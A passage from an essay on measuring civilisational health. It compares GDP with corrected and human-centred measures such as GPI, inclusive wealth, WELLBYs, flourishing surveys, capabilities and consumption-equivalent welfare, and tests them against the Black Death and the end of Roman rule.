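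However, not every gain compounds. A reform that makes an economy 1% larger once, without changing its later rate of growth, leaves it 1% larger a century later. A long run of growth also doesn't prove that growth will continue. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of possible human futures, calls Kardashev's assumption of continuous growth a speculation. Energy use can't compound for long on one planet because of the heat it releases. Output might, if the energy used per dollar of output kept falling. It fell by more than half in those 75 years, as energy demand grew six-fold and the economy grew 14-fold.

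The rise in average life expectancy from 47 to 74 over the same 75 years is strong evidence for Premise 2. Even the UN expert group, which wants governments to look beyond GDP, accepts that growth indirectly contributed to longer lives and lower infant mortality. It is harder to work out how much growth contributed. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared countries' incomes with their life expectancies at different dates. Life expectancy increased steeply with income among poor countries but hardly at all among rich ones. People at a given income also lived longer in the 1960s than in the 1930s. Preston attributed only 10–25% of the worldwide gain in life expectancy between those decades to rising incomes, and the rest to other causes, such as better public health.

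This weakens the premise without refuting it. Vaccines and antibiotics spread to countries that were still poor, but richer economies had done much of the work to develop them. The link is weaker among countries that are already rich. Hensher and colleagues note that American life expectancy was falling before COVID-19, partly because of opioid deaths, and the UN group reports that healthy life expectancy in Northern America stagnated and then declined despite strong GDP growth. The group also notes that living standards stagnated for many people during decades of the Industrial Revolution before average incomes rose; people who died in those decades did not benefit from the later rise.

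Premise 3 holds when GDP is compared with most alternatives. Countries publish GDP every quarter, under shared rules and in a single unit. Participants in the UN group's consultations warned that too complex a replacement could reinforce GDP as the default. But regular publication does not guarantee accuracy. When Ghana's statisticians updated their methods in 2010, their estimate of its GDP rose by about 60%. A similar revision in 2014 raised Nigeria's by 89%. Both increases came from changes in measurement, not sudden growth. A deeper problem is that even a precise GDP figure measures only output.

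Premise 4 bears most directly on risk. The economist Matthew Kahn found in 2005 that rich countries suffer about as many natural disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths from them. In 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti killed at least 100,000 people by most estimates, while a far more powerful one in Chile, with a magnitude of 8.8, killed about 500. Chile was much richer, although the depth and location of the earthquakes also mattered. Wealth reduces deaths only when it is spent on protection. Chile enforced strict building codes, and Kahn found that good institutions reduced deaths too.

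Growth also produces new hazards. The Consilience Project argues in *Development in Progress* (2024) that societies pursuing progress often harm things their definition of progress leaves out. One of its examples is leaded petrol. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking and made them more efficient. It also poisoned people, especially children, and the last country to ban it for cars did so a century later. One estimate attributes 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019 to lead exposure. The example shows that a measure of output can rise while an unrecorded harm accumulates, but not that growth did more harm than good overall, and the countries that led the removal of lead from petrol were mostly rich.

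A simulation in a later study also called *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) shows why present capability can be a poor guide to a civilisation's ability to continue. In the model, technological capacity rises by a fixed amount every year while a stock of resources runs down. One scenario, "Wild West", starts with 700 units of resources and uses 1.5 a year. Unless a chance disaster strikes first, the civilisation collapses after about 467 years and keeps 30% of its technology. Its technology score peaks just before the collapse. The researchers chose these values to explore different futures and don't claim to have observed them, so the model can't predict when a real society would fail.

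The argument's conclusion is also stronger than its premises justify. Longer lives and protection from disaster are human goods, and a person who recommends growth because it delivers them is treating growth as an indicator of those goods. If growth stopped delivering them, that person would have a reason to put them ahead of growth.

### Food as a small share of output

Agriculture produces about 4% of the world's GDP. A tempting way to estimate the damage from a failure in one sector is to multiply the sector's share of output by the size of the failure:

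Percentage loss of GDP ≈ share of GDP × percentage fall in the sector's output

By this formula, losing half the world's food would cost 2% of GDP, about the same as a mild recession.

Early estimates of climate damage contain reasoning of this kind. In *To Slow or Not to Slow* (1991), the economist William Nordhaus divided the American economy by its exposure to the climate. The sectors he thought warming might affect severely, chiefly farming, forestry and fishing, earned 3% of national income. Another 10% came from moderately exposed sectors, and he expected negligible effects on the remaining 87%. He estimated that about 3°C of warming would cost roughly a quarter of 1% of national income. To allow for effects he couldn't measure, he raised this to about 1%, and his hunch was that the total was unlikely to exceed 2%.

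Other economists made the argument more bluntly. Wilfred Beckerman wrote in the 1990s that a 50% fall in farm output would cut national product by only 1.5%. Thomas Schelling argued that a drastic fall in American farm productivity would raise the cost of living by 1 or 2%, by which time incomes would probably have doubled.

The ecological economist Herman Daly replied in *When Smart People Make Dumb Mistakes* (2000) that agriculture has a small share of output because food is plentiful and therefore cheap. A price reflects what people will pay for a little more of something, which is a poor guide to what they would pay to avoid losing most of it. If food became scarce, its price would soar, and so would agriculture's share of the economy.

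A simple model can show the size of the error. In it, people consume food and everything else, food starts at 4% of spending, and the output of everything else stays the same. The two are poor substitutes. The model uses a standard function with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, so doubling the relative price of food reduces the amount people eat relative to their other consumption by only about 13%.

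| Fall in food supply | Loss by the share formula | Loss with poor substitutes | Food's new share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 6% |
| 50% | 2% | 11% | 40% |
| 75% | 3% | 45% | 91% |

The formula works well for a small shortage but fails for a large one. Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that sector shares, measured as sales relative to GDP, give the right answer for small changes in productivity in an efficient economy. In 2019 David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended his result to larger changes and found that the difficulty of replacing oil had tripled the damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s. Even the losses in the last column understate the harm from a famine, because the model leaves out deaths.

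Nordhaus has a better defence than Beckerman because he did not expect warming to destroy half of America's crops. His estimates for farming ranged from a loss of about $11 billion to a gain of about $10 billion, partly because extra carbon dioxide helps some plants grow. Farmers can also switch crops, and countries can import food. If harvests changed that little, the share formula would do no great harm. This defence depends on the forecast, which critics such as the economist Steve Keen have also attacked, especially the assumption that most industries are safe because they operate indoors. Nordhaus has since raised his estimates. The 2023 version of his model, developed with Lint Barrage, puts the damage from 3°C of warming at 3.1% of world output.

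Risk managers may give extreme changes too little attention if they assess them with a formula suited to mild ones. A manager who ranked threats by the market value of the sectors they affect would put a failed world harvest below a slump in office rents. The same ranking would understate the loss of clean water, or of any other necessity that is cheap because it is abundant.

### Corrected measures

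Some economists have tried to repair GDP instead of replacing it. The best-known attempt is the Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI), which an American think tank called Redefining Progress introduced in 1995. Daly and the theologian John Cobb had published a forerunner in 1989. The GPI begins with household consumption and reduces it where incomes are unequal, on the grounds that an extra dollar does more for a poor person. It then adds the value of housework, volunteering and the services people get from assets such as roads and household appliances. It subtracts costs including crime, commuting, pollution, lost leisure and the depletion of natural resources.

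Hensher and colleagues set out Daly's reasoning. The first gains from growth are large because they provide food and shelter. Later gains are smaller, and each further step of growth does more harm. Once the extra harm exceeds the extra benefit, growth becomes "uneconomic" and makes people worse off. An index that subtracts harms should be able to show when this has happened.

In 2013 Ida Kubiszewski and colleagues combined GPI estimates for 17 countries and concluded that genuine progress per person had peaked in 1978, while GDP per person had kept rising. That result depends heavily on how researchers estimate the costs they subtract. The economist Eric Neumayer objected that some versions of the GPI assume the cost of replacing exhausted resources rises by 3% every year. After 40 years, the assumed cost of replacing each barrel of oil has more than tripled, so the index tends to fall regardless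 of how people's lives change. Researchers using the GPI make a careful argument about costs, but they have not observed that progress ended in 1978.

*Inclusive wealth* corrects a different fault. GDP is a flow, the output of a single period, and inclusive wealth is the stock of assets that future output will depend on:

W = (p₁ × K₁) + (p₂ × K₂) + (p₃ × K₃)

K₁ is produced capital such as machines and roads, K₂ is human capital such as health and skills, and K₃ is natural capital such as soil and fisheries. Each p is a *shadow price*, an estimate of what one more unit of that capital would add to people's well-being now and later, whether or not a market exists for it.

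If a country cuts down $30 million worth of forest, buys machines for $10 million and spends the rest on consumption, its GDP includes the whole $30 million. But its inclusive wealth falls by $20 million, because it has lost a $30 million asset and gained a $10 million one. Inclusive wealth is therefore a better indicator than GDP of capacity, as the first section uses the term.

Partha Dasgupta's 2021 review of the economics of biodiversity for the British Treasury reported that, between 1992 and 2014, global produced capital per person doubled and human capital per person rose by about 13%, while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%.

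Whether the gains made up for the loss depends on the shadow prices. If the invented country had spent all $30 million on machines, its wealth would be unchanged and its forest would still be gone. The UN expert group warns of a "sustainability mirage", in which growth in other capital masks ecological decline, and wants separate indicators for environmental limits. Correct shadow prices would solve much of this problem, since the last forest would have an enormous price, but nobody can observe that price before the forest is nearly gone. An analyst who used today's price would repeat the mistake about food.

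### The dispute over post-growth

Post-growth economists think that rich countries should stop pursuing growth. Some go further and advocate *degrowth*. Van Hoften and colleagues, quoting a widely used definition, describe it as "a planned and equitable downscaling of production and consumption" that improves well-being and the environment. A recession is not degrowth, because it is unplanned and usually hurts the poor.

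The best argument against measuring health by growth is that good lives need far less output than rich countries produce. Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan calculated in 2024 that decent living standards for 8.5 billion people, including housing, health care and transport, would take about 30% of the energy and materials that the world now uses. If that is right, the main obstacle to ending poverty is what the world produces and who gets it. Environmental damage makes the argument more urgent. Van Hoften and colleagues cite many studies in which resource use and ecological harm rise with GDP, and conclude that a measure of progress needs to include physical limits, well-being, justice and democracy. They reviewed 58 alternatives to GDP and found only two, one of them with several variants, that covered these criteria systematically.

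Defenders of growth doubt that anybody could carry out such a plan. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue in *Abundance* (2025) that voters would reject degrowth, and that fighting climate change requires building an enormous amount of clean energy and infrastructure. The 30% figure also depends on governments being able to redirect most of the world's production and share the results far more equally. Research on degrowth has weaknesses too. Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh reviewed 561 studies in 2024 and classed almost 90% of them as opinion rather than analysis, although van Hoften and colleagues point to published replies to the review.

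The two sides also disagree about whether economies can grow while doing less damage. Britain has roughly halved the emissions from its own territory since 1990 while its economy has grown by about 80%, though the improvement is smaller when emissions from imported goods are counted. Global emissions are growing more slowly than output, but they are still growing, and the effect on the climate depends on the total. The Energy Institute's review reports that carbon dioxide emissions from energy rose by 1.1% in 2025. Fossil fuels still supplied 86% of energy, even though renewables provided more of the year's increase than any other source.

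Critics such as the economist Paul Krugman warn that strict environmental policies could lower living standards. Van Hoften and colleagues also reply that this trade-off results from measuring progress by production and consumption. Their reply is only partly convincing. A better measure would stop governments from counting wasteful spending as a benefit, but it would not help a family that could no longer afford to heat its home.

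Japan's economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s, yet life expectancy there rose from about 79 in 1990 to about 84 in 2019, which suggests that a rich society can become healthier with little growth. But Japan's population has also aged, so a shrinking share of it works. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues found that output per working-age adult grew slightly faster in Japan than in the United States between 1998 and 2019. This makes Japan weaker evidence for post-growth than it first appears, and also suggests that slow growth in total GDP is not a reliable sign of decline.

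## Measuring health by how people live

If growth matters because it gives people longer and better lives, it makes sense to measure those lives directly. Human-centred measures do this, but they need an account of what makes a life go well. A life might go well because the person is satisfied with it, because she is free to do the things she has reason to value, because she has plenty of goods and leisure over many years, or because she would give up a lot to go on living. Economists and philosophers have built measures on each of these ideas. The measures mostly give similar results for famine and war, but different results for people who are content with very little and for people who are well off but have no say in how their society is run.

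### Reported satisfaction

The simplest way to measure how well people live is to ask them. British government statisticians ask people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). This method assumes that each person is the best judge of how their own life is going.

The *wellbeing-adjusted life year*, or WELLBY, turns the answers into a unit that officials can add up. One WELLBY is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction for one year:

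WELLBYs = number of people × change in satisfaction × years

Health services compare treatments by the years of healthy life they add, and the WELLBY extends that method to anything that affects life satisfaction. In 2021 the British Treasury advised officials to value a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

Suppose a health authority can afford only one of two programmes. The first gives therapy to 1,000 people with depression and raises their life satisfaction by 0.6 points for two years. That comes to 1,200 WELLBYs, worth £15.6 million at the Treasury's value. The second gives 20 people with heart disease ten more years of life each, at a satisfaction of 7. If death scores 0, the second programme produces 20 × 10 × 7 = 1,400 WELLBYs, 200 more than the first.

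But 0 is only the bottom of the scale, and someone might well prefer death to a life at 1. The limited survey evidence suggests that people put the break-even point at about 2. Each extra year then adds 5 points instead of 7, so the second programme produces 1,000 WELLBYs, fewer than the therapy. Anyone who uses WELLBYs to compare a risk of mass death with a risk of mass misery has to choose a break-even point, and the ranking may depend on that choice.

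The scale has other limitations for tracking a civilisation over a century. It stops at 10, so a society that averages 8 can gain at most two points, however much its members' lives improve. People also judge their lives against what they expect. A life rated 7 in 1950 might be rated 5 today, so flat scores could mean either that lives stayed the same or that lives improved and expectations rose with them.

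### Where rich countries score low

*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that asks about much more than satisfaction. It covers about 203,000 people in 22 countries, with nationally representative samples from all six populated continents, and the researchers plan to question the same people every year for five years. The World Values Survey and the Gallup World Poll don't follow the same individuals, so they can't show how a person's life changes after, say, a divorce or a new job.

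The researchers define flourishing as how close a person's life, including their community and surroundings, comes to being good in every respect. Their index averages people's answers, each from 0 to 10, to twelve questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. The researchers also calculate the index without the two financial questions, because scholars disagree about whether money is part of a good life or only a means to one.

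| | Without financial questions | With financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.47 (1st) | 8.10 (1st) |
| Mexico | 8.19 (2nd) | 7.64 (4th) |
| Tanzania | 7.48 (11th) | 7.19 (9th) |
| United States | 7.18 (15th) | 7.11 (12th) |
| Sweden | 7.04 (18th) | 7.10 (13th) |
| United Kingdom | 6.88 (20th) | 6.79 (20th) |
| Japan | 5.93 (22nd) | 5.89 (22nd) |

These scores have little to do with national income. GDP per head ranges from $80,412 in the United States to $1,326 in Tanzania, according to *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, which analyses the same survey. Yet Tanzanians score clearly higher than Americans on the ten non-financial questions. When the financial questions are included, the two countries' scores are too close to tell apart.

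Differences between groups of people are easier to recognise. Averaged across countries, people with an employer score 7.20 and unemployed people 6.51. Married people score 7.34 and separated people 6.77. People who attend religious services more than once a week score 7.67, compared with 6.86 for those who never go. These results come from the first round of interviews and don't show what causes what. Marriage may help people flourish, but flourishing may also make it easier to marry and stay married.

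The index alone does not justify concluding that Indonesia is in better health than Japan. Japanese people live more than ten years longer on average, which the index misses because it relies on people's ratings of their own health. One question on character is whether people "always act to promote good in all circumstances", which a modest person will hesitate to claim. People in some countries may also be more willing than people in others to choose the top of a scale.

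Rich countries do much better on another survey-based index. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* combines answers from 1.2 million people in 162 countries between 2009 and 2019, and ranks New Zealand, Ireland and Australia highest for flourishing. In the Global Flourishing Study, Australia comes 19th out of 22 on the non-financial questions. Both indices are meant to measure flourishing, so the low scores of rich countries must depend partly on which questions researchers ask, and when. The 162-country study also ranked Denmark, Finland and Switzerland highest on Cantril's ladder, a single question that asks people to place their lives between the worst and best possible, but 13th, 22nd and 12th on flourishing.

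The twelve questions in the Global Flourishing Study's index don't cover freedom or whether people have a say in how their country is run. VanderWeele and colleagues limited the index to the individual because they thought cultures might agree more readily about what is good for an individual than about the right kind of community or government. This makes the index easier to defend across 22 countries, but a population could lose its vote without any direct effect on its score.

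### Capabilities

In *Equality of What?*, a 1979 lecture, the economist Amartya Sen proposed looking at what people are able to do and be, rather than starting by asking them how they feel. He later used *functionings* for the things a person actually does or is, such as eating well or taking part in village life, and *capability* for the whole range of functionings open to her.

Sen's best-known illustration compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both have the same functioning, since neither is eating, but the person who is fasting could eat. Income is also an incomplete measure, because a wheelchair user and a runner with the same income can't do the same things with it, especially in a town without ramps.

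Sen refused to draw up a fixed list of the capabilities that matter, because he thought each society should settle its own by public discussion. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum disagreed. Some freedoms, such as a factory owner's freedom to pollute, deserve no protection, and she argued that without a list the theory couldn't say which ones do. Her own list has ten entries:

- life
- bodily health
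- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, which means being able to form and pursue one's own plan of life
- affiliation with others
- living with concern for other species
- play
- control over one's environment, both political and material

Nussbaum wants every person to reach a minimum level of each of the ten capabilities on her list. More of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

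Both writers had a strong reason to distrust reported satisfaction, because people lower their desires to match what they expect to get. The philosopher Jon Elster called these lowered desires *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen wrote of beggars, landless labourers and subjugated wives who take pleasure in small mercies because they could hardly get through life otherwise. A government that relied on reported satisfaction would find these people cheerful and have no reason to help them.

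Sen later found in Indian health statistics that people with shorter lives can report less illness. Kerala has long had one of the highest life expectancies of any Indian state and Bihar one of the lowest, yet in surveys Keralans reported the most illness and people in Bihar the least. The most likely explanation is that Keralans, with more schooling and better clinics, recognised illnesses that people in Bihar considered normal.

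One objection is that somebody has to decide when a preference is adaptive, and that person may be overruling people with different values. A nun who has taken a vow of obedience might resent being told that she is content only because she has adapted to her constraints. The capability approach handles her case fairly well, because if she can leave the convent, she still has the capability and has chosen not to use it. Measurement is more difficult, since statisticians can count the people who voted but have little evidence of freedoms that nobody exercises. In practice they often count functionings instead, as the Human Development Index largely does with length of life and schooling, and so lose much of the distinction between people who choose to fast and people who starve because they have no food.

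### Consumption-equivalent welfare

Most economists prefer to rely on the trade-offs people make rather than on lists of what is good for them. Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, combine consumption, leisure, length of life and inequality into a single number for each country. On their account, a good life is a long one with plenty of goods and free time.

The method starts with a person who is about to be born into a country at random. She doesn't know whether she will be rich or poor, or at what age she will die. Survey data show how much people of each age consume and how many hours they work, and mortality tables show her chance of reaching each age.

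The next step gives every year of life a score:

Utility of a year = ū + log(consumption) + value of leisure

Because of the logarithm, doubling a poor person's consumption adds as much to the score as doubling a rich person's. The constant ū sets the value of being alive, since death scores zero. The two economists chose it so that a 40-year-old American's remaining life would be worth about $6 million, in line with what Americans seem willing to pay for safety. The expected value of a random life in that country is the average score at each age multiplied by the chance of surviving to that age, summed over all ages.

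The last step converts the result into consumption. Suppose that everybody in the United States had their consumption multiplied by λ, with their leisure and length of life unchanged. For each country, the method finds the λ that would leave the unborn person indifferent between a random life there and a random life in this altered United States. With simplifying assumptions (no discounting or growth, and the usual bell-shaped spread of log consumption), the answer splits into parts:

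log λ = (e − e*)/e* × u + log(c/c*) + (v − v*) − ½(s² − s*²)

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v is the value of leisure, and s² is the variance of log consumption, which measures inequality. Stars mark the American figures, and u is the average utility of a year in the other country. Inequality lowers the score even if the unborn person doesn't care about fairness, because she would lose more by being poor than gain by being rich.

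Russia and Mexico show how this can change a ranking. The percentages below come from the study's full calculation, which also accounts for unequal leisure. Each percentage applies to the result in the row above.

| | Russia, 2007 | Mexico, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person (United States = 100) | 37.0 | 28.6 |
| Adjustment for length of life | −39% | −14% |
| Adjustment for share of income consumed | −22% | −2% |
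| Adjustment for leisure and inequality | +18% | −9% |
| Welfare (United States = 100) | 20.7 | 21.9 |

Russia's income was 29% higher than Mexico's, but its welfare was slightly lower, mainly because Russians died younger. The welfare gap is small enough that a modest error in the data could reverse it. France's income per person was 67% of the American level, but its welfare was 92%, because French people lived longer, worked much less and were more equal.

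Jones and Klenow found that welfare is highly correlated with GDP per person, although the deviations are often large. Western Europe is closer to the United States in welfare than in income. Many developing countries are further behind, partly because the formula values an extra year of life by how much a person consumes in it, so the same gain in life expectancy counts for less in a poor country.

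The index describes a country's present condition better than its direction. In their appendix, Jones and Klenow compare it with life expectancy, which summarises the death rates of a single year. The index assumes that leisure and mortality at each age will stay the same, so if a country has just begun to eradicate malaria, the index does not count the lives this will soon save.

It also describes an average person and leaves out population size, which Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2023) add in *Population and Welfare*. They find that if every additional life counts, global welfare has grown by more than 6% a year on average since 1960, while consumption per person has grown by about 2%. Mexico and South Africa rise sharply in the growth rankings, and China, Germany and Japan plummet. A country whose people prosper while its population shrinks does well on the per-person index but badly on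 the one that includes population.

### String quartets and the value of staying alive

A measure built on consumption also shares a problem with GDP. Statisticians calculate real growth by averaging the growth of every good, weighting each good by its share of spending. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that this average can fall when people become better off.

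His main example is an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. People can enjoy only so much food in a day, so each increase does less for them than the last. Then somebody invents the string quartet. The supply of performances grows by only 1% a year, so as food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their money on music. Growth in real GDP falls from 5% towards 1%. After a century, an economy growing at 5% would be almost 50 times as large as one growing at 1%. Yet people in the musical economy have as much food as they would have had without the quartets, and they also have the music.

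If the quartets later disappear, people have exactly the food they would have had if quartets had never existed, but real GDP is lower because it still reflects the earlier years of slow growth. Banning quartets at the start would have made GDP grow faster but left people worse off.

In another of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, as digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* already are. By the time each good does, people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Output of one good after another explodes and people keep getting better off, but the measured growth rate stays the same. He suspects that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

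Trammell says that in any given year, you should almost always prefer a random life in a high-GDP country to one in a low-GDP country. But he thinks GDP is only weakly linked to how well people live across the different paths technology might take from here. This is a judgement, because he doesn't try to estimate how likely each path is. Risk managers compare possible futures, with and without an event, and GDP's ability to rank today's countries gives them little reason to rely on it for that comparison.

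The same argument applies to indices, including Jones and Klenow's, that start from real consumption and add other things. Charles Jones has since worked on an alternative. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) try to infer how good people's lives are from what they will pay to stay alive.

The starting point is the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which governments use when deciding how much to spend on safety. Pethokoukis (2026) explains the calculation in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000 each year, then 10,000 workers together receive an extra $10 million for one additional expected death, so the VSL is $10 million.

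What a person will pay for safety depends on how good her remaining life is (W) and on how much she would enjoy spending the money on something else (m, the utility of one more dollar):

VSL = W / m, so W = VSL × m

Nobody can observe m, but saving gives a clue to how fast it changes. People who could earn 5% interest and still spend a dollar today must expect next year's dollars to do less for them. In the standard theory of saving, m therefore changes each year by ρ − i, where i is the interest rate and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. This gives:

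Growth of W = growth of VSL + ρ − i

The formula needs no price index and no assumption about which goods people buy. For the United States between 1940 and 2024, Trammell and Jones put VSL growth at 6.0% a year in current dollars, the discount rate at 1% and the interest rate at 4.7%. The value of a life therefore grew by 2.3% a year, or almost sevenfold over the period. A second estimate, which assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income, gives a fivefold rise. The conventional method, which assumes that extra consumption is worth less and less, gives only a doubling. New goods such as antibiotics could explain the gap. Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the 1830s, died of an infection that they could probably cure today for $10.

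Trammell and Jones acknowledge that the result is fragile. If the right interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, the value of an American life has fallen by more than half since 1940. The timing of the gains is also odd, since their first set of figures implies an almost ninefold rise by 1980, followed by a fall of about a fifth. The fall may have more to do with the data than with American lives, because the figures up to 1980 come from a study of young men's wages by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, while the 2024 figure is one the Department of Transportation uses. In an earlier post, *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell worried that we would learn little from combining the two, because different methods of estimating the VSL produce such different estimates.

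People also pay for safety for more than one reason. They may have become more afraid of dying because they stopped believing in heaven, or because more of them want to stay alive for somebody else's sake. Miners may have learned how dangerous mining was. Trammell takes the size of the gap as modest evidence for several such explanations and for the idea that life has become much better than economists thought.

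### Comfortable but powerless

In a hypothetical country, people live to 85 on average, consume as much as people in today's richest countries and rate their lives at 8 out of 10. A small council makes the laws, assigns the jobs and decides where everybody lives, and nobody outside it can overrule or replace its members. A second country is identical except that its people make these decisions for themselves. Some writers fear that AI could lead to a situation like the first country's, but a dynasty or an occupying power could equally fill the council's role.

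| Measure | Does it register a loss in the first country? |
|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | No, if people are equally satisfied |
| Capabilities | Yes |
| Consumption-equivalent welfare | No |
| Value of staying alive | Only if people mind, and still make the choices it relies on |

Measures of life satisfaction would detect no loss, because the case stipulates that people are equally satisfied. In practice, many people would object at first and their scores would fall. The worry is that their grandchildren, never having known anything else, might adapt fully, and scores would then recover although nothing had been restored. People who decide nothing may also doubt that what they do is worthwhile. The Global Flourishing Study's index might detect some of this loss through its questions on meaning, but not if people had stopped doubting.

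The inputs to Jones and Klenow's index (consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality) are the same in both countries, so λ is the same too. If the council shortened the working week, the powerless country would even score higher.

The capability approach detects the loss immediately, because it doesn't depend on how anybody feels. On Nussbaum's list, the people fall below the minimum for political control over their environment, and probably for practical reason as well, since they can't carry out a life plan without the council's approval. Neither good health nor high consumption can compensate for this. The assessment would be less clear if the people had handed over power in a free vote. Even then, their children, who had no vote, would grow up with fewer options than their parents had.

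Trammell and Jones's measure is the hardest to classify. They list freedom among the things it includes, and in principle they are right. If people value having a say and lose it, their lives become less worth preserving and they will pay less for safety. Suppose losing it makes life 10% less valuable to them. An error of one percentage point in the interest rate shifts estimated growth by one point a year, which over a decade would hide the whole drop.

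The measure also relies on choices that the council has taken away. Economists estimate the VSL mainly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, and a worker whom the council assigns to a mine can't bargain for it. Researchers might still learn something from what people spend on smoke alarms. But as the council takes over more decisions, researchers have less evidence of how much people value their lives.

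The difference between the two countries matters even to somebody who cares only about satisfaction, and who might say that the other measures are right to find nothing wrong because nobody is complaining. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit compares people like those in the first country to slaves with a kind master. The master may never mistreat them, but he could start tomorrow, and they would have no way to stop him. Sen made a related claim that no democracy with a reasonably free press has ever had a major famine, because its rulers have to face newspapers and voters. If he is right, a satisfaction score of 8 out of 10 is less secure in the first country than in the second, because the first has less capacity to protect it.

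## Plague and collapse as tests of the measures

Sensible measures of civilisational health give conflicting results for real events as well as invented ones. The Black Death killed roughly two fifths of western Europe's people, but many survivors later earned more. The end of Roman rule in the West emptied cities and shrank trade, yet skeletons from afterwards tend to be taller than those from the Roman period.

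### The Black Death

In October 1347 ships from the Crimea brought plague to the Sicilian port of Messina, and within five years it had spread across Europe and the Middle East. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) reviews research on its toll and consequences. Estimates of the share of people who died range from 30% to 60%, and the population-weighted average for 274 European localities is 39%.

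The death toll varied greatly. It was about 55% of the population in England and Scotland and 50% in Italy, France and Spain, but only 20–25% in Germany and central Europe. The Italian city of Trento lost about 80% of its people and nearby Verona 45%. These figures are rough, and estimates for Spain range from 30% to 62.5%.

The plague makes a good test because it killed people and left fields, livestock and buildings intact, so each survivor had more land to work with. A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that land is fixed and that output depends only on the number of workers:

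Y = L^0.6

Y is total output and L is the number of workers, both set at 1 before the plague. Because the exponent is below 1, each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. If 40% of the workers die, L falls to 0.6:

Total output = 0.6^0.6 = 0.74, a fall of 26%

Output per head = 0.74 / 0.6 = 1.23, a rise of 23%

If employers pay workers what one more worker would add to output, wages also rise by 23%, while landowners' total rent falls by 26%. Other death tolls give these results:

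| Share of workers who die | Total output | Output per survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −13% | +9% |
| 40% | −26% | +23% |
| 55% | −38% | +38% |
| 99% | −94% | +531% |

In the model, every death raises output per survivor, so by that measure the society does best when only one person is left. A real economy would break down long before then, because a handful of people can't keep up trade, crafts or irrigation.

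Some real economies did worse than the model even at the plague's actual death tolls. At first the plague disrupted nearly everything, and crops went unharvested. English real wages fell by about 20% in two years. In Florence the real wages of unskilled workers rose by 87% between 1348 and 1350, but output per head in northern Italy fell slightly. Over the next fifty years, wages and output per head rose by similar amounts in northern Italy, while in England wages rose greatly and output per head rose less.

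Spain doesn't fit the model. The model predicts that the loss of half of Spain's workers would raise output per head by 32%, but output per head fell steeply until the end of the century. Spain already had plenty of land for its population, so more land per worker helped little. It also lost customers and trading partners. The model leaves out the growth that comes from larger markets and finer specialisation, which economists call "Smithian" growth.

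Even where wages rose, the rise may exaggerate how much workers gained. The records mostly cover building workers and labourers on large farms, and they omit the number of days people worked. By one estimate, English peasants worked 264 days a year in the crowded late thirteenth century and 200–210 after the plague. Jones and Klenow's index would count the extra free days as leisure. The historian John Hatcher doubts that those days were so welcome, because fifteenth-century labourers could not rely on regular work.

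All of these averages leave out the dead. Suppose that ten villagers each produce one unit of output, four die, and the six survivors then produce 1.23 units each. The average rises by 23%. Averaging over all ten villagers, with zero for the four who died, gives 0.74, a fall of 26%. Even that figure understates the harm of the plague, because it treats a dead villager like one who has only stopped working.

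Including mortality in the measure helps only for a while. Jones and Klenow's index would have plunged in 1348 and 1349, when death rates were enormous. In a later year without plague, death rates would have been much lower and wages higher, so the index could have been higher than in 1347. The people who died in between would no longer affect it. Wage records also would not show that many people blamed Jews for the plague, and that attackers killed or drove out about half of Europe's Jewish communities while it lasted.

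Economic historians who report higher wages after the plague are describing how the survivors lived, and an average over survivors is the right statistic for that. It is misleading when a risk manager uses it to judge the plague itself. The ISO definition allows a risk to be a deviation for the better, so a manager in 1346 whose objective was long-run output per head could have listed the plague as an opportunity.

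### The end of Roman rule in the West

Western Europe lost much of its material wealth as Roman rule broke down. The city of Rome's population fell from around 1 million to 30,000. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) imagines a woman born in Britain in 360 who grows up in a prosperous market town where people use coins and speak Latin. By sixty, she lives in a country with no large towns and no currency. But an aristocrat in southern France might have noticed little change except in who collected his taxes.

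The losses reached well below the aristocracy. *Resource Depletion III* summarises the archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins's evidence of declines in the spread of good pottery, the supply of small copper coins and the ability of humbler people to read and write. The cheap pots and small change matter as evidence because ordinary people used them. According to Book and Sword, a history blog, stone houses and leak-proof tiled roofs also vanished north of the Alps. Morris's index falls too, because he estimates that energy capture in his western core declined from about 31,000 kilocalories per person per day in the first century to 25,000 by 700.

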